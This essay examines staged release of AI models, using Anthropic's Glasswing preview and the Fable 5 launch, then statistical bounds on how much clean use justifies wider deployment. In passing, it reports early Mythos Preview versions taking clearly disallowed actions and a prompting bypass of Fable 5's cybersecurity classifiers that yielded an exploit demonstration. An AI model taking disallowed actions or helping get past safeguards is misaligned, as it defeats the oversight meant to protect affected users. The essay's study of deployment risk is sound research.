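Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, after its staff had used early versions for six weeks. It decided not to make the model generally available, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the company reasoned that the software industry needed time to prepare. The restriction was therefore mainly a precaution, though Anthropic also promised to share what it learned.

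The first users belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Its terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and safety tests.

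On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Some came from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. By then, the original partners had had Mythos Preview for nine weeks and the new ones for at most a few days.

#### What Anthropic published

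Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, is mostly about software flaws. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were confirmed as high or critical. From this Anthropic estimated that the 6,202 reports would contain nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The estimate also depends on which reports were checked first, and Anthropic did not explain how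 it had chosen them. If the reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the rest will contain more false alarms.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. In a briefing for company boards, flyingpenguin (2026) contrasted the 23,019 reported flaws with only 75 fixes. That comparison is unfair, because Anthropic had not yet told software maintainers about most of the flaws. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws it had disclosed, or about 14 per cent.

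Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some information. Security researchers customarily wait up to 90 days before publicly describing a flaw, so that users can install a fix before attackers learn of it. But a company can follow this custom and still publish how many sessions its partners ran, how often the model did something harmful that nobody had asked for, and whether any partner tried to misuse it. Neither the May update nor the June announcement included such figures. The system card does report rare cases of Anthropic's models taking clearly disallowed actions, including some by early internal versions of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic published it on the day the partners' phase was announced.

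#### How far the preview informed the release of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a new model, on 9 June with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. On the same day, Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Until then the partners had been using a predecessor, so they began using the new model at the same time as the public.

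Like the vetted users of Argon without its guardrails, the partners could not show how well the public version's safeguards worked. Anthropic recognised a similar limit in April. To check its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, it relies partly on threat intelligence and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. The system card for Mythos Preview says Anthropic would base both on its generally available models because it was releasing Mythos Preview in an unusual way.

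The timing also suggests that the decision depended more on new safeguards than on the partners' record. Anthropic wrote on 22 May, and again on 2 June, that no company it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. On 9 June it declared its own strong enough. In the announcement, it cited a bug bounty in which more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. It added that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief test. It mentioned Glasswing as an example of the good such models can do and as the place where Mythos 5 would be used next, but did not cite it as evidence that the safeguards worked.

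Glasswing may have helped in ways Anthropic did not describe. Nine weeks of requests from real defenders would be useful for training a classifier to recognize legitimate security work. The partners' discoveries also confirmed that the model could find dangerous flaws, which was a good reason to block a wide range of requests. But evidence that a model is dangerous without safeguards does not show that it is safe with them, and in the published case for Fable 5, that evidence of safety came from testers. The promised public report on Glasswing was due by 6 July, according to flyingpenguin, nearly four weeks after the release.

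Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic went from giving only a handful of organisations access to releasing a public version in less than three months. Glasswing had about 200 member organisations, while Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 acknowledges that general availability created new ways for harm to arise, but judges the risk from the model's own misbehaviour to be very low.

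### Finding faults quickly and exposing more people to them

Some people would take this as an argument for releasing systems widely and early. After AI Overviews gave some users faulty answers, Google wrote that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature", and it made more than a dozen technical improvements within about two weeks. A small group might have used the summaries for years without asking how many rocks to eat, the question that led to one of the faulty answers.

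Everyone who uses a system is exposed to its faults until the developer repairs them. Suppose a fault causes one failure in every 10 million uses, and users report one failure in five. On average, the developer will receive the first report after five failures, or 50 million uses, whether the users are a small group or the whole public. A vetted group would take about 500 days to reach that point at 100,000 uses a day, and the public would take half a day at 100 million uses a day.

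The early failures do equal harm in both cases, but broad release leads to more failures during the repair. If the developer needs three days to fix the fault, the public will suffer about 30 more failures in that time, while the vetted group will probably suffer none. Broad release therefore saves more than a year but adds about 30 failures. That is well worth it if each failure is a bad cooking tip, but not if each one helps somebody break into a hospital's computers.

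The calculation assumes that whoever finds a fault is willing to report it. This is reasonable for accidents, which users may report because they are annoyed or amused. But an attacker who finds a way past a safeguard wants to keep using it, and the victims may never have used the AI system. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people. When the risk is misuse, people may find faults quickly after a broad release without the developer learning of them.

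The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards may be weaker evidence for broad release than it first appears. Researchers at Amazon found a prompting technique that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Their report led the US government to impose export controls three days after the launch, and Anthropic suspended the model as a result. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that weaker models could do the same things and reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

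But Anthropic did not say whether the researchers found the bypass before or after the public release. They also worked for a company whose cloud division was a Glasswing launch partner, so they were not ordinary members of the public. The case fits at least as well with the view that a few capable people can find such a fault if they have the safeguarded version and a reason to attack it.

### Designs between a vetted group and everyone

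In stratified admission, a developer lists the kinds of use it expects after the wide release and reserves places for each. If the developer in the invented example had reserved 30 per cent of its 100,000 preview uses for languages other than English, it could have expected 60 failures among them instead of two, and estimated their failure rate much more precisely. A developer can also give a rare but worrying kind of use more places than its expected share of use, then reweight the results to correct for this.

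In Anthropic's rollout, the second group of Glasswing partners came closest to representing future users, because the company deliberately added industries that the first group had mostly lacked. But it chose those industries for the damage that an attack on their software could do, not for their resemblance to Fable 5's future users. All the partners in the group were still defenders who had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

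Stratified admission works only for kinds of use that the developer has thought of. If the developer instead admits applicants at random, the group will contain unexpected kinds of use in roughly their natural proportions, although a small group may miss the rare ones. The applicants still waiting also provide a comparison. If a randomly chosen tenth of applicants get a coding agent and their projects then lose more files on average than those of the other applicants, the agent is the likely cause. However, a lottery samples only applicants, not the wider public, and it admits people with bad intentions as readily as anyone else. The developer can combine the two methods by drawing lots within each reserved group and keeping some places for applicants who fit none of its categories.

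A developer can pay red-teamers and bug-bounty hunters to stand in for attackers. They supply some of the evidence that a preview with friendly users lacks, and they have a reason to report what they find. Their work shows how hard a safeguard is to break, but not what share of the public will try, so the developer still has to guess that share when estimating how often the safeguard will be broken.

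Anthropic used another compromise when it released Fable 5, restricting what people could ask the new model instead of who could use it. Requests that the classifiers flag go to Opus 4.8, an older model that was already on sale, so they carry roughly that model's risks. In early data, more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no such switch. The public could therefore expose the new model's faults in ordinary work, while its most dangerous abilities stayed mostly out of reach. When the blocking succeeds, however, public use doesn't show Anthropic how Fable 5 itself would handle the blocked requests. Anthropic wants to narrow the restrictions on biology, and it planned to give a small number of researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

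## How much use, and how much time, a phase needs

Even a preview with the right mix of users can be too small to rule out rare mishaps. If DALL·E 2's users had made their first 3 million images without a mishap of a given kind, OpenAI could have ruled out only rates above about one in a million images. The same calculation applies to any phase that ends without such a mishap.

### The bound for a clean record

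Suppose each use of a system has the same probability p of causing a mishap, and the outcome of one use has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs enough uses to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.

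| Mishap rate to rule out | Clean uses needed | Time at 10,000 uses a day | Time at 1 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 months | 3 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years | 30 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 82 years | 10 months |

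The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true rate were p or higher, a record this clean would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below p, which also depends on how likely a rate of p or higher seemed before the phase began.

A developer can still support the claim after one mishap, but the requirement rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p, provided the developer leaves the system unchanged. Repairing the fault changes the system, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

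The bound is a best case, since it assumes that nothing changes and every use is relevant. It is still useful for checking optimistic claims, because a claim that fails under these ideal conditions can be rejected without arguing about the real ones. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who has worked on this problem for self-driving cars defends such idealised calculations because people still claim great safety on far too little evidence.

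### The driving benchmark

The best-known use of this calculation is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the death rate for self-driving cars is no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

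Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. By the 3/p rule, that record could rule out only rates above about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the rate for human drivers.

The company would need many more miles to estimate the death rate than to put an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that, for cars exactly as deadly as human drivers, an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. Safer cars would need even longer, because deaths would be rarer.

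A popular AI service can accumulate uses much faster than 100 cars accumulate miles, but a small group of vetted users usually can't generate use that quickly. Developers rely on such groups when the possible harm is worst.

### What prior confidence can save

A company already knows something about a car before putting it on the road, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) works out how much driving the company needs if it counts that knowledge. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, takes two inputs. The first is an engineering goal, which is a failure rate ε well below the rate p that the company wants to demonstrate. The second is the prior confidence θ, which is the probability that the car already meets the goal.

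Many different beliefs about the failure rate fit those two numbers, and the method uses the least favourable. When the record is clean, this means assuming that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and that a car that misses the goal has a rate barely above p, where it is hardest to tell apart from a safe one. After n clean miles, the probability that the rate is below p is then at least:

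θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for n gives roughly ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers. A company that was 90 per cent confident beforehand that its cars met this goal would need 69 million clean miles, a quarter of the RAND figure, to show that they were as safe as human drivers. If it was 10 per cent confident, it would need 476 million. At 50 per cent, the same formula gives about 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure.

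The saving therefore depends on being nearly sure, before the car first drives on public roads, that it is far safer than it needs to be. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a company could get this confidence from a separate safety system that does something simple, such as stopping the car, and does not rely on machine learning. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional means. But Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author of the 2019 paper, admits in his slides, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, that claims this strong are "not commonly believable as of now".

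Developers of general-purpose AI have even less basis for high prior confidence. A permission system that stops a coding agent from touching certain folders is simple enough to verify, and could justify such confidence about those folders. Classifiers like those on Fable 5 are themselves machine-learning systems, so they don't offer the same assurance.

A strong prior also makes the required mileage very sensitive to a single death. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, considered a stricter claim of about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. With 90 per cent prior confidence, their formula requires about 190 million miles if there are no deaths. If there is one, it requires 3.9 billion, about 20 times as many. After a death, the least favourable assumption becomes that a car meeting the claimed rate would be almost perfect, so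 the death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

### When many sessions count as few

All these calculations treat each use as independent, but real sessions come in clusters. Colleagues work on the same code with the same tools, and a customer's software may send nearly identical requests thousands of times a day. If the first of those requests does no harm, the rest probably won't either, so the developer learns little from them.

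In a hypothetical preview, 20 organisations each run 10,000 sessions with a coding agent, 200,000 in all. The agent has a fault that appears only with an unusual file format. One organisation in a hundred uses the format, and there the agent destroys a file in one session out of a hundred, so the overall rate is one in 10,000 sessions. If the sessions were independent, the developer should expect 20 destroyed files, and the chance of seeing none would be about two in a billion. But there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 20 organisations uses the format, in which case the developer sees no destroyed files.

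Survey statisticians account for clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions in each group and ρ is the correlation between sessions in the same group. Dividing the total number of sessions by the design effect gives the number of effectively independent sessions. In this example ρ is only about 0.01, but m is 10,000, so the divisor is about 101 and the 200,000 sessions are equivalent to only about 2,000 independent ones. A clean record would rule out rates above roughly one in 660, whereas 200,000 independent sessions would rule out rates above one in 67,000.

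More sessions from the same organisations hardly help. If each of the 20 ran 20,000 sessions, the effective number of sessions would rise by about ten. If the developer spread the original 200,000 sessions over 40 organisations, the effective number would nearly double, to about 3,900. A developer will usually learn more about rare mishaps by admitting more organisations than by letting the existing ones do more.

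The formula is only a rough guide. Statisticians use it to estimate the precision of averages, and it may not give the right probability of seeing no rare events. A developer that has seen no mishaps also can't measure how they cluster. It could measure ρ for a more common fault, but the mishaps may cluster differently.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, used a different model, in which the outcome of each run can depend on the run before. Correlation is positive if a failure is more likely just after another failure. They proved that if an assessor gives any probability to positive correlation, and is sure that the system has some faults, a long enough clean record will reduce the confidence that the assessor can safely claim.

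Even a good system that fails once in 100,000 runs should have failed by the time it has done several million. If it hasn't, the assessor has to take other explanations more seriously, such as that every input so far has been easy or that the checks on its results are missing failures. How likely the checks are to miss failures depends on the developer's monitoring.

If the system might have no faults, clean runs no longer reduce confidence, but they can raise it only up to a limit. By Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who is 70 per cent sure that a system is fault-free, and gives positive correlation a 5 per cent probability, can never be more than about 93 per cent confident. Few people would give a general-purpose AI model much chance of being fault-free, so the less favourable result, in which clean runs can reduce confidence, is more relevant here. A few failures can help, because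 they show that failures are possible and that somebody would notice them.

Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence made little difference in some cases and an enormous difference in others. In one example with 100,000 tests and no failures, an assessor who assumed independence could be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about 5 in 100,000. An assessor who gave positive correlation a probability of just 0.35 per cent could only claim a rate below one in ten.

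### Harms that take time

A developer can find rare mishaps sooner by adding users, but not mishaps that develop slowly. If a million people each use a system once on the same day, the developer has a million sessions but no evidence about what happens to someone who uses it for a month.

Some harms build up in the user. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) uses the term "longitudinal effects" for harms from chatbots that grow, or only appear, with longer use. Its examples include emotional effects and the loss of skills. Other harms begin in a single session but surface much later. If a coding agent makes a mistake in a company's year-end accounting routine in March, the company may not notice until December. A patient attacker can also spread a plan over weeks of sessions that each look innocent.

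The 3/p rule still applies to slow harms, but the developer has to count users it has followed for long enough instead of sessions. To rule out a harm that affects one user in a thousand within four weeks, it needs about 3,000 users whom it has followed for the full four weeks. If the number of users doubles every week and nobody leaves, only one user in sixteen has been there long enough to count.

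#### A four-week experiment

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured an effect that a short test would have missed. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, a model with published weights, to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to one of the versions and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 89 per cent completed the study. For comparison, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

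After the first conversation, participants rated the friendship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided friendship. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, participants' sadness when the week's conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions, and faster for the friendship-seeking ones. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

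A developer that tested these models for a day would have seen that people liked the friendly ones but missed the growing distress. Most of the increase in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access, so some of it may have been a reaction to the ending rather than a sign of steadily growing attachment. Even so, the developer would have had to follow the same people to the end to find it. Four weeks is already twice as long as Google's vetted users had Argon before the wider release.

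#### Other evidence on duration

Some effects of repeated use appear sooner. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal problems every other day with an AI that readily affirmed their views, and others with a neutral one. The first group moved closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice, and this shift appeared early. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social contacts over the three weeks, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend significantly less time with other people.

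A longer phase doesn't help much if the developer has nothing to compare its users with. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reported that participants became more emotionally dependent on chatbots over four weeks, but the study had no group that went without one. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), an updated version found no significant effects from the chatbot types and tasks assigned to participants. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. A developer that studies its heaviest users has the same problem. Admitting people at random from a waiting list would avoid it.

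Keeping track of people becomes difficult over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached only 439 of them about 12 months later. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. But 63 per cent of the participants were missing from the follow-up, so the effect among everyone who started could be larger or smaller.

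Sometimes a longer phase would not help, because the developer needs to look beyond its usage logs. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which people did better at arithmetic and reading tasks while they had an AI assistant. When they lost it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had one. Sessions of 10 to 15 minutes were enough to produce this effect. The developer's logs would show only the successful sessions with the assistant, so collecting more months of them would not reveal what happened afterward.

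### Learning from near misses

A developer that can't wait for 300 million uses can study precursors, more frequent events that sometimes lead to the mishap. A near miss is a precursor that stopped short of harm, as when a coding agent tries to delete the wrong folder and the user refuses permission. The reasoning depends on a simple product:

mishap rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes a mishap

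Counting crashes or injuries instead of deaths can greatly reduce the miles needed. In the year that Kalra and Paddock used, US drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, about 174 for every death. By the 3/p rule, about 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a self-driving car crashes no more often than people do. The same comparison for injuries would take about 3.9 million injury-free miles. A company with a modest fleet can drive either distance.

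To turn such a result into a claim about deaths, the company has to assume that a crash of its cars is as likely to kill somebody as a human driver's crash. That assumption may be wrong, because a self-driving car could avoid most minor bumps in car parks and still fail to see a pedestrian at night. If the company's cars crashed half as often per mile as human drivers, but each crash was four times as likely to be fatal, they would kill twice as many people per mile.

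The company can check this assumption directly only by observing deaths, the events it was trying not to wait for. After 300 crashes without a death, the 3/p rule would put the chance that a crash is fatal below one in a hundred, but that limit is still higher than the human figure of one in 174.

For the coding agent, the developer may be able to measure the second factor separately. If the agent asks to delete a wrong folder in one session out of a thousand, 10,000 sessions will contain about ten such requests. The developer can then plant similar requests in a harmless test environment and count how often users approve them. If users approve one in a hundred, the estimated mishap rate is one in 100,000 sessions. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 300,000 sessions without a mishap. But the estimate holds only while users read the requests as carefully as they did in the test, and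 it no longer applies once the developer lets the agent act without asking.

Precursor counts can mislead, as they have with self-driving cars. Companies record a "disengagement" when a safety driver takes over from the software, and the number per mile has tended to fall as the software improved. Zhao and colleagues warn that treating this number as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. As the software gets better, drivers may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to step in when they should. The count would then fall partly because drivers were missing emergencies. Judging safety by this count also gives companies an incentive to reduce disengagements rather than danger.

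Strigini proposes recording how often a car's safety monitor has to act and how it responds. A developer could do the same with an AI system's safeguards, counting the dangerous actions that reach each one and the share it stops. A fall in blocked actions would be evidence of greater safety only if the safeguard had not become worse at blocking them.

Precursors of slow harms are harder to choose. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the early shift towards asking an AI for advice might be a sign of lower satisfaction with other people to come, though a single trial can't establish how reliable that sign is. Developers can collect user ratings after every session, but in Kirk and colleagues' experiment these would have been misleading. Over the weeks, participants found the friendship-seeking versions of the AI less engaging, which might have looked like fading attachment, but their distress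 at parting from them grew.

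## Calculating how far one phase justifies the next

If a coding agent completes 100,000 tasks without a mishap, its developer can rule out mishap rates above about one in 33,000. But to decide whether to open the agent to more people, the developer needs the probability that the next phase will also pass without a mishap. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out a cautious way to calculate this probability. Their example was self-driving cars, but they wrote that the reasoning applies to the early use of any system.

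### From a clean record to a forecast

The calculation starts with the developer's prior confidence θ, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a given mishap. A system without such a fault will never cause the mishap, however long people use it. With probability 1 − θ, the system has such a fault and causes the mishap at some rate p.

After n uses without a mishap, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the next m uses will also be free of mishaps:

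[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The denominator is the chance of getting the clean record, and the numerator is the chance of getting that record followed by m more clean uses.

The developer doesn't know p, so it has to assume something about it. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warned that treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely is incautious, even though it looks cautious. Most of those rates are so high that a handful of clean uses rules them out, so confidence rises very quickly. A developer that began with a θ of 50 per cent and saw 100,000 clean tasks would be 99.9995 per cent confident that the next 100,000 would also be clean. Under the least favourable assumption about p, it would be only 83 per cent confident.

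Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the least favourable assumption is always a single rate. A clean record improves the forecast only if the developer spreads its belief over several rates, because the record then makes the high ones less likely. The worst rate lies between the extremes, since the first phase would have exposed a very high rate and the next phase would probably be safe at a very low one.

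To find the worst case, let x stand for (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first phase without a mishap. If the next phase has k times as many uses (k = m/n), the faulty system gets through both with probability xᵏ⁺¹. The formula becomes:

[θ + (1 − θ)xᵏ⁺¹] / [θ + (1 − θ)x]

Because p is unknown, x could be anything between 0 and 1 however long the first phase was, so the formula's lowest value depends only on θ and k, not on the number of uses. For the same θ, a developer with 1,000 clean uses that plans 5,000 more has the same worst-case confidence as one with a million clean uses that plans five million more.

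For a prior confidence of 0.90 and k = 5, the lowest value is about 0.94, at an x of about 0.69. A faulty system with that x had a 69 per cent chance of producing the clean record, so the record lowers the probability of a fault only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the fault is present, the chance of a mishap in the longer second phase is about 84 per cent, which makes the overall chance of a mishap in that phase roughly 6 per cent (84 per cent of 7 per cent). After 100,000 clean tasks, the most worrying fault would be one that causes about one mishap per 270,000 tasks.

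### How much prior confidence the next phase needs

Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future use over which the worst-case probability of no mishap stays at or above a chosen level. A developer can also work backwards from the size of the next phase to calculate the prior confidence that phase would require.

At its lowest point, the formula equals (k + 1)xᵏ, a condition that also appears in a more general solution by Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for θ gives:

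θ / (1 − θ) = [c / (1 − c)] × [k / (k + 1)] × x, where xᵏ = c / (k + 1)

The table shows selected results for 95 per cent confidence. Bishop and colleagues published the prior confidences. Before the system is used, worst-case confidence in any future period is θ, so the last column gives the confidence added by the clean record as 95 per cent minus the unrounded prior.

| Next phase as a multiple of all use so far (k) | Prior confidence needed | Added by the clean record |
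|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 45 percentage points |
| 1 | 0.82 | 13 points |
| 3 | 0.90 | 5 points |
| 5 | 0.92 | 3 points |
| 10 | 0.93 | 2 points |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.3 points |

In the last row, the developer needs to be 94.7 per cent confident before the first phase to be 95 per cent confident after it.

### Converting uses into time

The horizon is an amount of use, so how long it lasts depends on how quickly use grows. If the rate of use stays constant, a horizon of five times past use lasts five times as long as the system has already run.

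Suppose instead that the system gains the same number of users every week. Weekly use is then proportional to the time t since the start, and total use is proportional to t². The horizon ends h weeks from now, when total use has reached k + 1 times its present level:

(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

For k = 5, h is about 1.45t, so a year of clean operation supports roughly another year and a half. This ratio holds whether the system gains ten users a week or ten thousand, as long as the number is steady.

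Popular AI products can grow faster than that. If use doubles every week, total use also doubles, and the horizon is log₂(k + 1) weeks. For k = 3 this is two weeks, however long the clean record becomes, because future use grows as fast as the record does.

A sudden expansion can also cut the horizon sharply. Bishop and colleagues describe a fleet of five self-driving vehicles that runs for 24 months without a mishap on a restricted site, such as a mine. With k = 5 and no new vehicles, the horizon would be another ten years. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about 10 months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. In both cases the horizon recovers as long as the larger fleet has no mishaps.

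### A hundredfold rise in use

Suppose the 100,000 clean tasks came from a limited preview in which users gave the coding agent 4,000 tasks a day for 25 days. Before the preview, the developer was 90 per cent sure that the agent had no fault that would make it destroy a customer's files. The developer wants to be 95 per cent sure that the agent won't do so in the next phase. The table gives a horizon of about three times past use, or 300,000 tasks, which would last 75 days at the preview's pace.

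The developer then opens the agent to everyone, and use rises a hundredfold to 400,000 tasks a day. The horizon is still 300,000 tasks, but the agent now reaches it in 18 hours. Over the next 25 days people will give the agent 10 million tasks, so k is 100 and the worst-case probability of no destroyed files is 90.5 per cent, half a percentage point above the developer's confidence before the preview. If that initial confidence had been 50 per cent, the worst-case probability would now be 51.6 per cent.

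The developer's confidence in the wide release therefore comes almost entirely from whatever justified the original 90 per cent, such as its code reviews, laboratory tests and permission system. Growth on this scale is realistic, since at the September 2022 rate DALL·E 2's users would have needed about five months to make a hundred times as many images as were made in its first phase.

With smaller steps, each phase would help justify the next. Starting from 90 per cent, the developer could make each phase three times as large as all the use before it: 300,000 tasks, then 1.2 million, then 4.8 million. It would pass 10 million tasks during the fourth phase and could claim at least 95 per cent confidence at the start of each one. Starting from 50 per cent, it could add only a fifth of past use at a time and would need 26 phases to reach 10 million. As a rough guide, a clean record adds a useful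 amount of confidence when the next phase is between one and three times all past use, and very little when it is more than ten times.

The developer was 90 per cent sure at the outset that the agent had no relevant fault, so by its own estimate the chance of a mishap ever occurring was at most 10 per cent. The 5 per cent risks in the four phases therefore cannot be added together to give 20 per cent. Smaller steps do not reduce the overall chance of a mishap, because a fault that appears once in 270,000 tasks is as likely to appear somewhere in the first 10 million whether the developer gets there in one step or four. Smaller steps help because fewer people are using the agent when the fault first appears, and because the developer has time between steps to look for faults in other ways.

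### What has to be true for the forecast to hold

The calculation treats each use as independent. Bishop and colleagues consider this a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare, but clustering of the kind that hid the file-format fault also weakens the evidence from a clean record here. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an extreme case in which each outcome repeats the one before. A system that fails more than once in 10,000 uses then still has up to a 99.99 per cent chance of passing any number of tests.

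Because k is a ratio, clustering distorts it less if both phases are equally clustered. But suppose 20 organisations supplied the preview's 100,000 tasks and 10,000 organisations supply the next phase's 10 million. The next phase then has 100 times as many tasks but 500 times as many organisations. If tasks within an organisation are much alike, 500 is the safer value to use for k.

The developer also has to keep the system the same, as under the "proven in use" rules. If the developer changes the agent between phases, Bishop and colleagues would still let it use the old record, provided it can show convincingly that the change did not make the agent less safe.

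The mix of uses has to stay the same too. A developer can gauge how serious a change is by calculating the ratio k separately for each kind of use. If 1 per cent of the preview's tasks were in languages other than English and 30 per cent of the next phase's will be, a hundredfold rise overall is a three-thousandfold rise for those languages. For attacks, which nobody attempted in the preview, k is infinite and the developer has only its prior confidence to rely on. The same applies when the developer lets an agent act with less supervision.

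Undetected mishaps have a similar effect. If the developer notices only one mishap in ten, 100,000 tasks with no detected mishap provide about as much evidence as 10,000 tasks in which every mishap would be noticed. A next phase three times as large as past use is then effectively thirty times as large, and with a 90 per cent prior, worst-case confidence falls from 95 per cent to about 91.

The hardest assumption to accept for a language model is that it might have no relevant fault at all. Bishop and colleagues thought this plausible only for very simple systems, and not for the machine-learning software that drives a car in traffic. A permission system that guards certain folders might be simple enough, but a developer could hardly assign a high probability to its coding agent never writing code with a dangerous flaw.

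### Allowing for a small mishap rate

Bishop and colleagues extended the calculation to systems that are very good but not fault-free. The developer replaces "no fault" with "a mishap rate no higher than ε", where ε is very small, and θ becomes the developer's confidence in that claim. The calculation conservatively assumes that a good system's rate is exactly ε. If the next phase is short enough that ε times the number of uses is close to zero, the table is still nearly right.

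In their example, a company is 80 per cent confident that its car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants to be 90 per cent confident that its tests will be free of accidents. Each stage can be up to three times as large as all the driving before it. One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third, at 10,000 kilometres per car per month. After these 13 car-months without an accident, the company has a horizon of 39 more car-months, enough to run nine cars for 4.3 months. The approximation holds for about the first 100 car-months, or a million kilometres, because even at the assumed maximum rate the chance of an accident over that distance is 1 per cent.

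AI services can exceed such a limit very quickly. Suppose the best claim a developer can defend is that its agent causes at most one mishap per million tasks. If the agent had exactly that rate, its chance of completing 10 million tasks without a mishap would be 0.005 per cent. However long the agent's clean record, the developer could never claim 95 per cent confidence that the agent would avoid a mishap over more than about 51,000 further tasks, which is three hours of use at 400,000 tasks a day.

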